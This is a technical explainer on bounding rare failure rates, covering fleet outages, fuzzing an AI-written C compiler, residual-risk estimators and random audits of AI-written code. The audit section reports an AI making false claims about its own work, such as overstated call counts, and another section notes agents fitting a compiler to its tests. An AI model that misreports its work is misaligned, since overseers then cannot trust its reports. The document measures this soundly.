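Suppose the fleet has 10,000 servers and runs the update for 100 days without a failure. That makes a million server-days, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million server-days. At that rate, one server in the fleet would fail about every 33 days. If 80% of the servers then stop responding in one afternoon, that is 8,000 failures in a day, compared with an upper bound of 0.03 per day on average.

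The bound applies only to the conditions that occurred during those 100 days. A clean record can support a separate bound for each combination of conditions, based on the number of days that had it. In the example, 100 days would include about two with both a peak and reduced capacity. If neither day had a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability under those two conditions is 78%. If no day had all three conditions, the bound for that combination is 100%.

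The final report describes another case of the same problem. The defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in the standard Windows deployment. No matter how many machines ran standard Windows without trouble, they provided no evidence about the gateway.

### Ten thousand servers are not ten thousand trials

Counting a million server-days also counts the same evidence many times, because all the servers ran the same code and, on any given day, experienced much the same traffic and loss of capacity. The correction for families of related tests divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here a family is the *m* = 10,000 servers on one day, so a million server-days count as 100 trials if the correlation ρ is 1, and as only about 200 if it is one half.

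Counting days instead of server-days gives a far weaker bound. After 100 clean days, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a fleet-wide failure is about 3% a day, or about eleven days a year. This assumes the days are independent, which they may not be, since a maintenance job or a traffic shift can last for several days.

Correlation also changes how much harm a given average failure rate does. In the example, 8,000 servers fail together once every 750 days, an average of about eleven server failures a day. If eleven of 10,000 servers broke down independently each day, automatic systems would reroute their traffic to spare capacity and users would notice nothing. Spare capacity gives much less protection when one cause can stop most of the fleet.

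A large fleet supplies many independent trials for some defects. If a failure depends on something in the individual request, as the login failure depended on the code 000000, a server that handles a thousand unrelated requests provides a thousand trials. If it depends on the load across the whole fleet, all the servers together provide one trial a day. The number of independent trials therefore depends on what triggers the failure, which nobody knows for a defect that hasn't been found yet. A cautious team would calculate the bound both ways and rely on the weaker one.

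### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, engineers install a new version on a small share of servers, watch for trouble, then install it on more. If something goes wrong, they return the servers to the previous version, which is called a rollback. Many companies also use feature flags, switches that turn off a piece of new code without a new installation.

If a team installed an update on 1% of its 10,000 servers for a day, a defect that crashed every updated server at once would take down 100 machines instead of 10,000, and the team would know what to undo. For rarer failures, the arithmetic is the same as in testing. If the update makes one server in a thousand fail each day, independently of the others, those 100 server-days have a 9.5% chance of exposing the defect. A second stage with 1,000 servers for three days raises the chance to just over 95%. Running the update on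 production machines with real traffic also removes some of the mismatch between laboratory conditions and the operational profile.

Microsoft's repairs after a different incident applied both practices to recent changes. *Azure status history*, which covers the company's cloud platform, reports that engineers rolled back a change that had slowed the service. They were also changing how paused operating system updates resume, so that the updates would roll out in stages instead of restarting across many gateways at once. Backup gateways would receive an update only after the first gateways had fully recovered from theirs.

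A staged rollout is much less likely to catch a failure that needs a rare combination of conditions. In the invented fleet, a two-week rollout has a 1.9% chance of including a day when all three conditions occur together. If that day fell in the first stage, about 100 servers would lock up and the team could restore the old version the same afternoon. In the other 98.1% of rollouts, the update reaches every server without causing a failure. Monitoring also misses the defect, because a control chart flags an unusual rate of errors and the defect causes none until the conditions coincide.

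By November, engineers could no longer simply undo the July update. Lamanna said that rollback, flighting (Microsoft's term for releasing software in stages) and feature flags were "unable to quickly revert the change". Rollback works best when trouble starts just after an update, because the timing suggests the cause. On 12 November the most recent changes were the shift in traffic and the loss of capacity, and neither was a defect. A team that releases 20 changes a day has 2,000 possible causes to consider after 100 days, and later changes may depend on earlier ones. Jules Duvivier, a security engineer quoted by Stokel-Walker, pointed out that Microsoft's engineers therefore had to diagnose and repair the defect while customers were still cut off.

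Restarting the servers didn't help, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Engineers wrote an update that reverted the faulty code and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. They took groups of servers out of service, installed the update and restarted them before letting traffic return. Lamanna said they did this to large parts of the infrastructure at a time, for example more than half of a region. A team would normally choose a much slower rollout, but a fast one risked less because most of the gateway was already down.

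### Tests that could have exposed the defect

The 13 November update removed the contention and presumably also any benefit of the July fix. According to 365Fanatic, Microsoft's further repairs extend into 2027, and some have no date yet.

The most direct way to find such a defect beforehand is to load-test the most powerful machines in service as well as the weaker ones, raising the load until something fails. On the 64-core server in the example, the lock would reach its limit at 50,000 requests a second, probably within minutes, even if no tester had thought of maintenance or Teams. A test that stopped at the highest load yet recorded in service, perhaps 46,500 requests a second, would miss the defect despite coming within 7% of the limit.

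Some defects depend on a particular combination of conditions, not just on total load. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 on/off conditions have 1,048,576 combinations. Testing every setting of every group of three conditions takes far fewer runs. There are 1,140 groups with eight settings each, but each run tests one setting of every group, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 9,120. This works only for conditions the testers have listed. They can easily omit the number of processor cores, because it is a property of the machine rather than something they switch on or off.

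Like the test with the hand-picked login code of zero, these tests can find the defect but can't bound its failure rate. Bounding the rate would also require records of how often the load in service reaches 50,000 requests a second, and in the example, 100 days of records would most likely contain no such day.

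## An AI-written C compiler tested with random programs

Microsoft's load tests missed a defect because they covered too few kinds of machine and traffic. Varied inputs are easier to get when testing a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Its inputs are programs, and a computer can generate millions of different ones. In early 2026, John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, used generated programs to test a C compiler that AI agents had written for Anthropic.

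### How the agents built the compiler

Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the compiler at the same time. Carlini (2026) explained in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that each agent ran in an endless loop. It picked a task, wrote a small file to mark it as taken, and merged the result into a shared codebase. The agents had no internet access, and nobody actively supervised them. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000.

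Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, since agents working without supervision will solve the wrong problem if the tests accept wrong answers. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was especially hard to test because it either worked or didn't, and all 16 agents kept running into the same bug. Carlini therefore used GCC, a long-established human-written compiler, as a trusted reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the cause was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and testing further mixtures narrowed it down.

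The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as SQLite, PostgreSQL, Redis and other large programs. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. But it relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimizations turned off. Towards the end of the project, bug fixes and new features often broke things that had worked.

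The agents had used test results to guide their work, so the 99% figure mostly shows how well they had fitted the compiler to those tests. It can't be used to estimate how often the compiler handles a new program correctly. A kernel that starts is good evidence that the compiler translated much of it correctly, but starting it runs only part of its code.

### Comparing compilers on the same program

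In a *miscompilation*, the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that computes the wrong thing. This is worse than a crash, which the programmer can see. To detect a miscompilation, a tester needs an oracle (a way to determine the correct output), which a random program normally lacks.

*Differential testing* gets around this by compiling the same program with several compilers and running each result. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more, a majority vote suggests which. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a program generator called Csmith for this purpose. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables, so only one line of output per compiler has to be compared.

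The hard part is generating programs that have only one correct result. The C standard assigns no meaning to some operations, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. If a program performs one, it may give different results under two flawless compilers. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of this *undefined behavior*, and 52 more cases in which the compiler may choose between several results. Csmith avoids both by analyzing the code as it generates it and by wrapping risky arithmetic in safety checks.

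Those checks clutter the code and can hide patterns that a compiler would otherwise try to optimize. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a later generator, YARPGen, that instead tracks every value while it generates the program. If *a* + *b* would overflow, it substitutes *a* − *b*. Tracking the values also lets YARPGen compute the correct output, whereas Csmith needs a second compiler for comparison.

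Differential testing misses any mistake that all the compilers share. Knight and Leveson's students had made many shared mistakes, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggested this was because most compiler bugs occur in steps that work on the compiler's internal form of the program, which differs a lot between compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in human-written compilers. Every compiler they tested miscompiled at least one program, even one with a machine-checked proof, whose bugs were in the unproved parts.

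### The 11 bugs

An early report on GitHub found that Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. With samples this small, the true rates could be from about 8% to 22% for Csmith and 2% to 11% for YARPGen. Both ranges are above the 1% failure rate that a 99% pass rate might suggest.

After seeing these results, Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen against the compiler in a loop. Whenever the compiler translated a program incorrectly, a tool called C-Vise shortened the program, typically to a few lines that still triggered the bug. Regehr then gave the short version to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. For further guidance, Codex had only GCC and LLVM, the other major open-source compiler, to compare against.

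Rare bugs are very hard to pick out until the common ones are gone, so it helps to fix each bug before looking for the next. At a failure rate of 5%, testing 200,000 programs in a night produces 10,000 failures, and almost all of them come from the few most common bugs. Livinskii and colleagues noticed that one bug might affect 1% of test programs, another 0.01% and another 0.0001%, a spread much like the one Adams found in IBM's products.

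Judging by Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 bugs it fixed involved the width or sign of whole numbers. The same 32 bits represent 3,000,000,000 if the program declares the number as unsigned and −1,294,967,296 if signed. Dividing by 3 should give 1,000,000,000 in the first case and −431,655,765 in the second, so the compiler has to keep track of which kind of number it has. The two readings are the same for values from 0 to 2,147,483,647, so confusing them does no harm in that range.

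One bug was in division by a constant. The compiler had a fast method that works only for numbers within the signed 32-bit range, but the compiler wrongly treated many unsigned numbers as being within that range. Half of all unsigned 32-bit values are too large for this method. One of the miscompiled programs Regehr published divides 3,357,492,005 by 3.

Another bug affected negated constants. In C, `-8u` is unsigned, so it wraps around to 4,294,967,288. The compiler could treat it as a signed −8 instead. Both values have the same 32 bits, so a program that only stores or adds such numbers in 32 bits would still work. The mistake shows up when, for example, the program extends the number to 64 bits or checks whether it is greater than zero.

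Only one bug did not involve width or sign. It came from a shortcut for `if` statements that merges a comparison and the jump that depends on it into fewer instructions. The compiler sometimes used this shortcut even when an instruction between the two had loaded an unrelated value into the same register, a storage slot inside the processor. The program then took the wrong branch.

Ordinary test programs probably missed the sign errors because they mostly use small positive numbers, whereas YARPGen picks many constants close to the limits of each integer type. Tests can also miss bugs in code that they do run. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite, the share of GCC's lines that the tests ran rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. But Csmith found many bugs that the suite had missed, presumably because its programs ran the same lines with unusual combinations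 of data and language features.

Regehr thought most of the bugs were mistakes people would make writing a compiler without reading the C standard carefully, and could not recall finding one like them in GCC. The fixes impressed Regehr more, although Codex went badly wrong once, when C-Vise had produced a test program with undefined behavior. Regehr noticed and discarded that fix, but did not try to judge whether the others were good beyond seeming to work.

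### What 200,000 clean programs can show

After the 11 fixes, YARPGen ran overnight and produced about 200,000 programs, all of which the compiler translated correctly. Regehr then ran Csmith overnight, again with about 200,000 programs and no miscompilations.

The Csmith result is the more impressive of the two. Regehr had found all 11 bugs with YARPGen, yet fixing them also reduced the failure rate on Csmith programs from about 14% to zero in 200,000 programs. The compiler needed only those 11 fixes to look correct on both kinds of program, although Regehr had thought it quite possible that the agents had tailored it so closely to their own tests that it could never handle C in general.

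Each night with no miscompilations found gives a 95% upper bound, by the rule of three, of 3/200,000, or 1.5 miscompilations per 100,000 generated programs. The rule applies because each generator draws its programs independently. But a bug that affects one generated program in a million would still have had an 82% chance of going undetected on any one of these nights.

The bound is weak evidence of how good the compiler is. Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through 11 releases of GCC, at five optimization settings each. The releases miscompiled between 5.4 and 42.6 programs per 100,000, so by this measure the repaired AI-written compiler is better than all of them. But those versions of GCC performed complicated optimizations, and most bugs that random testing finds in mature compilers are in such optimizations. Claude's compiler hardly optimizes. Regehr concluded that it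 isn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

The bound doesn't carry over to programs that people write, because a generator has its own distribution of programs, which can leave out features that people use constantly. In 2011, Csmith could not generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. The version of YARPGen that Regehr used leaves out function calls and most loops.

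A generator that never produces floating-point numbers can't find a bug that affects only programs that use them. Suppose a compiler mistranslates one in a hundred such programs, and 30% of the programs people write use floating-point numbers. Then the compiler mistranslates 3 in 1,000 of all the programs people write, which is 200 times Regehr's bound.

Both generators also produce only valid programs, so they can't check whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), written by a developer of several commercial compilers, found that Claude's compiler handled many obscure features of C. Its main weakness was accepting invalid code, such as arithmetic on whole data structures.

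Random testing can also overstate how often a bug affects real programs. Generated programs are full of extreme values and strange combinations, so a bug that affects one in 1,000 of them may almost never affect a human-written program. Still, some of these bugs do matter in practice, since application developers independently reported about 10% of the LLVM bugs that YARPGen found.

### Why a generator stops finding bugs

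Every generator eventually finds very few new bugs in a given compiler. Livinskii and colleagues argued that this happens because the generator's biases prevent it from exercising some parts of the compiler, not because the compiler has no bugs left. Fixing bugs strengthens this effect, since developers remove the bugs that the generator can trigger and leave the rest.

The history of GCC and LLVM supports this. Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in both when other methods found many more. YARPGen later found 83 in GCC and 62 in LLVM. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr's *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* reports that a new version, aimed at the code that optimizes loops, then found 122 bugs in various compilers. *Mutators*, rules for altering existing programs, are another source of variety. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators*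 (2025) derived 587 of them from 1,760 old bug reports for GCC and LLVM.

An old generator can become useful again when the compiler changes. RISE, an industry project that supports software for RISC-V processors, runs Csmith and YARPGen against GCC continuously and finds new bugs that GCC's test suite misses. For the same reason, the bound for Claude's compiler applies only to the version that Regehr tested. If agents add more features, they might well break the compiler again.

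### Estimating the chance of a new bug

While a generator is still finding bugs, the failures so far provide some evidence about the bugs it hasn't found yet. Suppose 10,000 random programs produce 100 failures, and the testers trace each failure to one of seven bugs.

| Bug | Programs that triggered it |
|---|---|
| A | 62 |
| B | 24 |
| C | 8 |
| D | 3 |
| E | 1 |
| F | 1 |
| G | 1 |

By the *Good-Turing estimate*, the chance that the next test reveals a new bug is about the number of bugs seen exactly once divided by the number of tests, which here is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The next program has about a 1% chance of failing, but only about a 0.03% chance of failing because of a bug that isn't in the table. If the developers fix all seven bugs without adding any, the failure rate on such programs should fall to about 0.03%.

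To see why this works, let *pᵢ* be the trigger rate of bug *i*. The probability that it appears exactly once in *n* tests is *n* *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all bugs, known and unknown, gives the expected number of bugs seen once. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of

*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

over all bugs. Each term is the probability that a bug stays hidden for *n* − 1 tests and appears in the next one, so the sum is the chance that a test shows something new. (If one test could trigger several bugs, it would be the expected number of new bugs.) Nobody needs to know how many bugs there are or how rare they are. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German Enigma cipher.

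With only three bugs seen once, the 0.03% estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and unlike the rule of three, it doesn't give an upper bound. Testers also need to know which failures share a cause. That's fairly easy for crashes, which usually come with an error message, but hard for miscompilations. Yang and colleagues had no automatic way to match wrong outputs to bugs, so they reported only the rate of wrong outputs from their million programs. If the testers in the example mistook two failures from bug A for two separate new bugs, the estimate would rise from 3 to 5 in 10,000.

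### Residual risk when no test fails

Neither of Regehr's final runs had any failures, so no bug was seen exactly once and the Good-Turing estimate would be zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) is about *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme suggested counting paths through the program's code, which testers see more often than bugs, and treating each path as a species, the way ecologists count insects. A crash that nobody has seen yet counts as a new species, so the chance of finding any new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. *Residual risk* is Böhme's term for the chance of finding a new bug after a fuzzing campaign that found none.

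Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a human-written library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimate of 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of such paths had fallen to 95 and the estimate to 0.8 in a million. No input had caused a crash.

If those inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a limit of about 2.4 crashes per 100 million inputs, about thirty times lower. Böhme's figure is higher because it counts every new path as a possible crash. Unlike a count of clean runs, it shows how much the fuzzer still has to explore. Like Regehr's bound, it applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

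The inputs were not independent, though. Böhme used AFL, a *greybox* fuzzer, which records which code each input runs, keeps any input that reaches new code, and alters the kept inputs to make new ones. Suppose a bug is reached only if a file starts with four particular bytes. Picking all four at random succeeds once in 4.3 billion attempts. If the program checks one byte at a time, a greybox fuzzer can keep an input that gets the first byte right and then work on the second. Once it has three bytes right, a random choice for the fourth succeeds once in 256 attempts. An estimate made at the start would be far too low, because the bug becomes easier to find as the fuzzer runs.

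Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, called this *adaptive bias*. They found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who uses one to decide when to stop might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggests. They proposed two new kinds of estimator to correct the bias.

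*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) later tested both kinds of estimate in 24-hour campaigns on eight widely used programs, comparing each estimate with what further fuzzing found. The kind that uses only the most recent part of the campaign understated the chance of reaching new code by at least a factor of 100 in every program. The kind that makes a separate estimate for each saved input erred on the safe side but was typically about 70 times too high.

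Lee and Böhme also found a problem in ordinary, non-adaptive fuzzing. Testers often count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and a single unusual input may run a thousand new blocks. In one of their invented examples, the hundredth test raises the number of blocks seen once from 4 to 1,021, so the Good-Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. They instead counted the tests that had run at least one block seen once. There were three such tests, which gave an estimate of 0.03. In non-adaptive fuzzing of the eight programs, this change reduced the typical error to about a fifth of what it had been.

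Fuzzing still reaches new code much more often than it finds new bugs. On four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day, the Good-Turing estimate was about 120 to 3,600 times the actual chance of finding a new bug, and the improved estimate was still about 40 to 350 times too high. These estimates can help a team decide whether another day of fuzzing is worthwhile, but they are much too rough to show that a failure rate is near one in a million.

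### Miscompiled programs in NVIDIA's ptxas

In May 2026, a new generator found failures in ptxas, the mature, human-written compiler that NVIDIA supplies to produce the final machine code for its graphics processors. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) reported 40 miscompiled programs after three days of fuzzing, and a total of about 80 after another week. Some of these programs probably trigger the same bug, so there are likely fewer bugs than programs. Many of the failures needed only fairly ordinary sequences of instructions.

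Lebar, who had worked on compilers for about ten years, expected a handful of bugs after a few weeks. An earlier fuzzer, written with Codex in January, had taken weeks to find five bugs in one part of LLVM. This time AI agents wrote the entire fuzzer, and Lebar never looked at its code. ptxas is closed source, so Lebar couldn't fix one bug and move on to the next as Regehr had done. Instead, the agents changed the fuzzer after each discovery to stop it from triggering the same bug.

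That is an efficient way to find different bugs, but the results cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The mix of test programs changed after every discovery, and Lebar did not report how many programs the fuzzer ran in total. The 80 programs could be out of a hundred thousand or a billion.

Lebar found bugs at a similar pace in the part of LLVM that produces code for AMD's graphics processors. When both fuzzers began finding bugs more slowly, Lebar asked Claude to read LLVM's source code instead, using 50 agents at a time. They reported a possible bug every four minutes in the AMD part and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors. This cost more than $10,000 in one afternoon. Some of the reports were wrong, and the bugs were less serious on average than those from the fuzzers, which each came with a failing program as proof.

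One of the roughly 30 reports Lebar had checked was very serious. LLVM could split an atomic store, a write to memory that other parts of a program must see completely or not at all, into two separate writes. The program goes wrong only if something else reads the memory between the two writes. Lebar guessed that this would be harmless 99% of the time and corrupt data the other 1%, and thought the bug would have been very hard to find with a fuzzer.

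## Auditing a random sample of AI-written changes

Compilers are unusually easy to test because a generator can produce as many test programs as needed and another compiler can provide the correct output. Most AI-written changes have neither a test generator nor a reference to check against, but a team can still choose some of the changes at random and have someone examine them closely. This *random audit* can estimate or bound the defect rate of the whole batch, including the changes that nobody reads.

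### An audit of an AI's statements about its code

In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) audited the record of Extractor, a project that recovers message formats from Apple's compiled programs. Claude models wrote all 21,000 lines of the project, plus a test suite of similar size, in response to 678 user instructions. Because Leith had the session transcripts as well as the code, Leith could check what Claude had told its user against what the code did.

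Codex split Claude's 678 responses into 9,967 components. Leith kept the 6,818 that a reader would be most likely to notice, such as concluding paragraphs and summary tables. About two-thirds of these were simple facts, for example how many tests had passed. An ordinary random sample would have contained few explanations or diagnoses, so Leith used a *stratified* sample. This means dividing the population into groups and drawing from each separately, which allows extra draws from the small groups. The sample had about 3,900 components.

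For each component, a script gathered evidence by re-running code and searching the project's history. Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex then judged separately whether the component was right. These are Claude's verdicts:

| Kind of component | Judged right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | 2,321 of 2,461 | 94.3% | 93.3–95.2% |
| Explanation of how code works | 381 of 418 | 91.1% | 88.0–93.5% |
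| Diagnosis of a problem's cause | 275 of 308 | 89.3% | 85.3–92.3% |
| Proposed fix or design | 565 of 712 | 79.4% | 76.2–82.2% |

Codex's figures were within 1.6 percentage points of these. The last row understates accuracy because it counts 107 proposals as inaccurate only because the user didn't adopt them. Without them, accuracy was 93.4%. One of the false claims was that four functions ran "millions of times", although Claude's benchmark had counted fewer than 300,000 calls to each of them half a minute earlier.

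A human researcher then checked 400 of the AI judges' verdicts, including 200 in which the judges had reported an error. The researcher agreed with 98.2% of the verdicts on facts, 98.0% on explanations, 96.6% on diagnoses and 93.3% on proposals. Correcting the disagreements would have moved the accuracy figures by 0.6 points at most, so the AI judges were good enough to measure error rates of 5% to 20%.

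The audit covered Claude's statements and proposals, not defects in shipped code. A program can be sound or defective regardless of whether its author described it correctly. In a separate analysis of 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code, Leith found that tests exposed a real error before Claude committed the code on 15 of them (14.3%). Eight of the errors were in the tests themselves, four were in the program, and three were failures to update existing tests after a correct change. Finding out how many errors got past the tests would require an audit of the committed changes.

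### How many changes get no review

Such an audit is useful even alongside ordinary code review, because many AI-written changes don't get reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects, using data that ends in the summer of 2025. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, which leaves 16% with any visible human involvement.

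A maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read it. The share of pull requests with no recorded review also varies greatly between projects. In projects where Duma and colleagues had pull requests from both agents and people, 28.9% of the agents' had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of the people's. In the remaining projects, about 74% of the agents' pull requests had none.

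Newer data shows that human review of agents' pull requests has become much more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, counted only merged pull requests. The share of agents' pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for people's pull requests stayed at 14%.

Much of this review comes from the person who started the agent. In an average project, that person was the only human to take part in 40.1% of agent pull requests, whereas the author was the only human participant in 21.5% of pull requests written by people. Agarwal and colleagues point out that independent review has increased if the agent counts as the author, but has sharply declined if the agent counts as a tool, because the person who started it is then checking their own work.

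Even if somebody reviewed every change, the team wouldn't know how many defects its reviewers miss. A random audit of merged changes can measure that.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have been auditing batches this way for about a century. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how to decide from a sample whether to accept a batch of goods, with as little inspection as possible. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used the approach for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The wartime plans became a military standard and later the international standard ISO 2859. The latest edition of its main part, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), appeared in January. ISO recommends the standard for records and administrative procedures as well as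 manufactured goods, so it would not be strange to apply it to a batch of code changes.

A simple plan needs a batch (the industry calls it a *lot*), a sample size *n* and an *acceptance number* *c*. Inspectors draw *n* items at random and accept the batch if at most *c* of them are defective. If a fraction *p* of a large batch is defective, the probability of acceptance is the sum of

*n*!/(*d*!(*n* − *d*)!) × *p*ᵈ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

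for every number of defective items *d* from 0 to *c*. When *c* is zero, only one term is left, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is the chance of a clean record behind the rule of three.

Plotting the probability of acceptance against the true defect rate gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates it for a sample of 52 items and an acceptance number of 3:

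| True share of defective items | Chance that inspectors accept the batch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
| 4% | 84.5% |
| 7% | 50.2% |
| 10% | 22.3% |
| 12% | 11.5% |

Any plan can reject a good batch (the *producer's risk*) or accept a bad one (the *consumer's risk*). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a rate of about 4% for agent pull requests, and a batch with that rate would pass this plan more than five times out of six. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, so the plan separates good batches from bad ones more sharply.

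A rejected batch usually goes back for complete inspection. If inspectors replace every defective item they find in rejected batches, then under this plan no more than about 3.7% of outgoing items are defective on average. That share peaks when 6% of incoming items are defective, because better batches contain fewer defects and inspectors reject most of the worse ones. With batches of 10,000 items, 3% of them defective, complete inspection of rejected batches would raise the average number of items examined per batch from 52 to about 750.

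ISO adds rules for changing the amount of inspection over time. Inspectors tighten it when quality falls, and after a long run of good batches they can take smaller samples or skip some batches. The rules apply to a series of batches from one producer using one process. For AI-written code, a new model or a substantially different set of instructions should probably count as a new process, so a good record would often stop counting within months. A separate part of the standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers isolated batches and is therefore the closer match for a one-off audit.

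NIST stresses that the purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide what to do with a batch, not to estimate its quality. The same random sample can serve both purposes, but a team that wants to know about rare defects needs a bound on the defect rate as well as an accept-or-reject decision.

### Drawing 3,000 changes from 100,000

Suppose AI agents have written 100,000 changes for a company. An auditor draws 3,000 of them at random, reads each one closely, and finds no defects. Assume for now that the auditor recognises every defect, so none of the 3,000 has one.

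The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the defect rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The exact calculation for a finite batch gives nearly the same answer. Each defective change has a 97% chance of not being sampled, so if the batch contains *D* of them, the probability of missing them all is about 0.97ᴰ, which falls below 5% when *D* reaches 99. A clean audit is therefore compatible with up to 98 defective changes among the 97,000 that nobody read.

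| Defective changes in the batch | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

The audit has a 97% chance of missing a single disastrous change (first row). To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to read 95,000 of the 100,000 changes.

The bound depends on how many changes the auditor reads, but the chance of finding a particular defect depends on what fraction of the batch the auditor reads. If the batch had ten million changes, a clean sample of 3,000 would still bound the defect rate at 0.1%, but the chance of drawing a single bad change would drop to 0.03%. A fixed rule such as "review 10% of everything" therefore gives a weak bound for small batches and may require far more reading than necessary for large ones.

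If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, auditing 3,000 changes takes 1,000 hours. One person would need about 500 years to read the three million clean changes required for a bound of one in a million, so reading alone can't realistically establish a rate that low.

Audits of real code will usually find defects. If two of the 3,000 changes are defective, the best estimate for the batch is 67 defective changes, and the 95% upper bound rises to about 0.21%, or 210 changes. Fixing those two doesn't fix the others, but the auditor now knows what kind of mistake to look for. If one defect is a line like `if not issued`, a text search through all 100,000 changes can find every similar line in seconds, and the team can check each one.

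A thousand test runs provide much less evidence if they tend to fail together. A random audit avoids this problem because it draws changes at random from the whole batch, so the bound holds for that batch even if an agent made the same mistake in 50 different changes. This advantage is lost if an auditor saves time by picking 30 days at random and reading 100 changes from each, since changes made on the same day may share defects. The bound also doesn't apply to next month's changes unless the same process produces them.

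### When the reviewer misses defects

Real reviewers overlook things. A reviewer's *catch rate*, *s*, is the share of real defects that they flag. It loosens the bound just as an imperfect oracle does in testing, to about 3/(*s* × *n*). For the audit of 3,000 changes, this gives:

| Catch rate | 95% upper bound on the defect rate | Defective changes that could be in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 |
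| 80% | 0.125% | 125 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 200 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 |

To use the formula, the team has to know *s*. It can mix changes with known defects into the sample without telling the reviewer and count how many the reviewer flags. If the reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the catch rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Using 27%, the cautious choice, raises the bound to about 0.37%. Invented defects may be easier to spot than real ones, so it is better to use real changes that later needed a repair, as developers have done to measure an AI reviewer of Linux kernel patches.

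An average catch rate can also mislead. A reviewer might catch 90% of ordinary mistakes but only 5% of timing errors, like the split memory write that Lebar's agents found in LLVM. In that case, 3,000 clean readings give an upper bound of 0.11% for ordinary mistakes but 2% for timing errors, or 2,000 changes in the batch. Rare failures are more likely to come from hard-to-catch errors, because reviewers and tests remove the obvious ones first.

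### When the reviewer raises false alarms

Reviewers also flag sound changes by mistake. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sound changes, and one change in a million has a real defect. Even a reviewer who never misses a defect will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every true one.

In the audit of 3,000 changes, the same reviewer would raise about 30 false alarms if every change were sound. Taken at face value, that is a defect rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times the real one. If the team knows the false-alarm rate *f*, it can try to correct for it. When a fraction *d* of changes is defective, the share of changes flagged is

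*a* = *s* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*)

and solving for *d* gives

*d* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

With 45 alarms in 3,000 changes, a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the estimated defect rate is 0.63%. But chance could easily add or remove 11 false alarms, which would move the estimate by 0.45 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate is really 1.2%, the estimate falls to 0.38%. The correction works for defect rates of several percent but is useless for rates well below the false-alarm rate, because a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate then outweighs all the real defects.

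In Leith's audit, AI judges disagreed with a human on 1.8% of verdicts. That is low enough for measuring an error rate of nearly 6%. But if those disagreements were false alarms, there would be 18,000 of them in a million verdicts, far too many to detect an error rate of one in a million.

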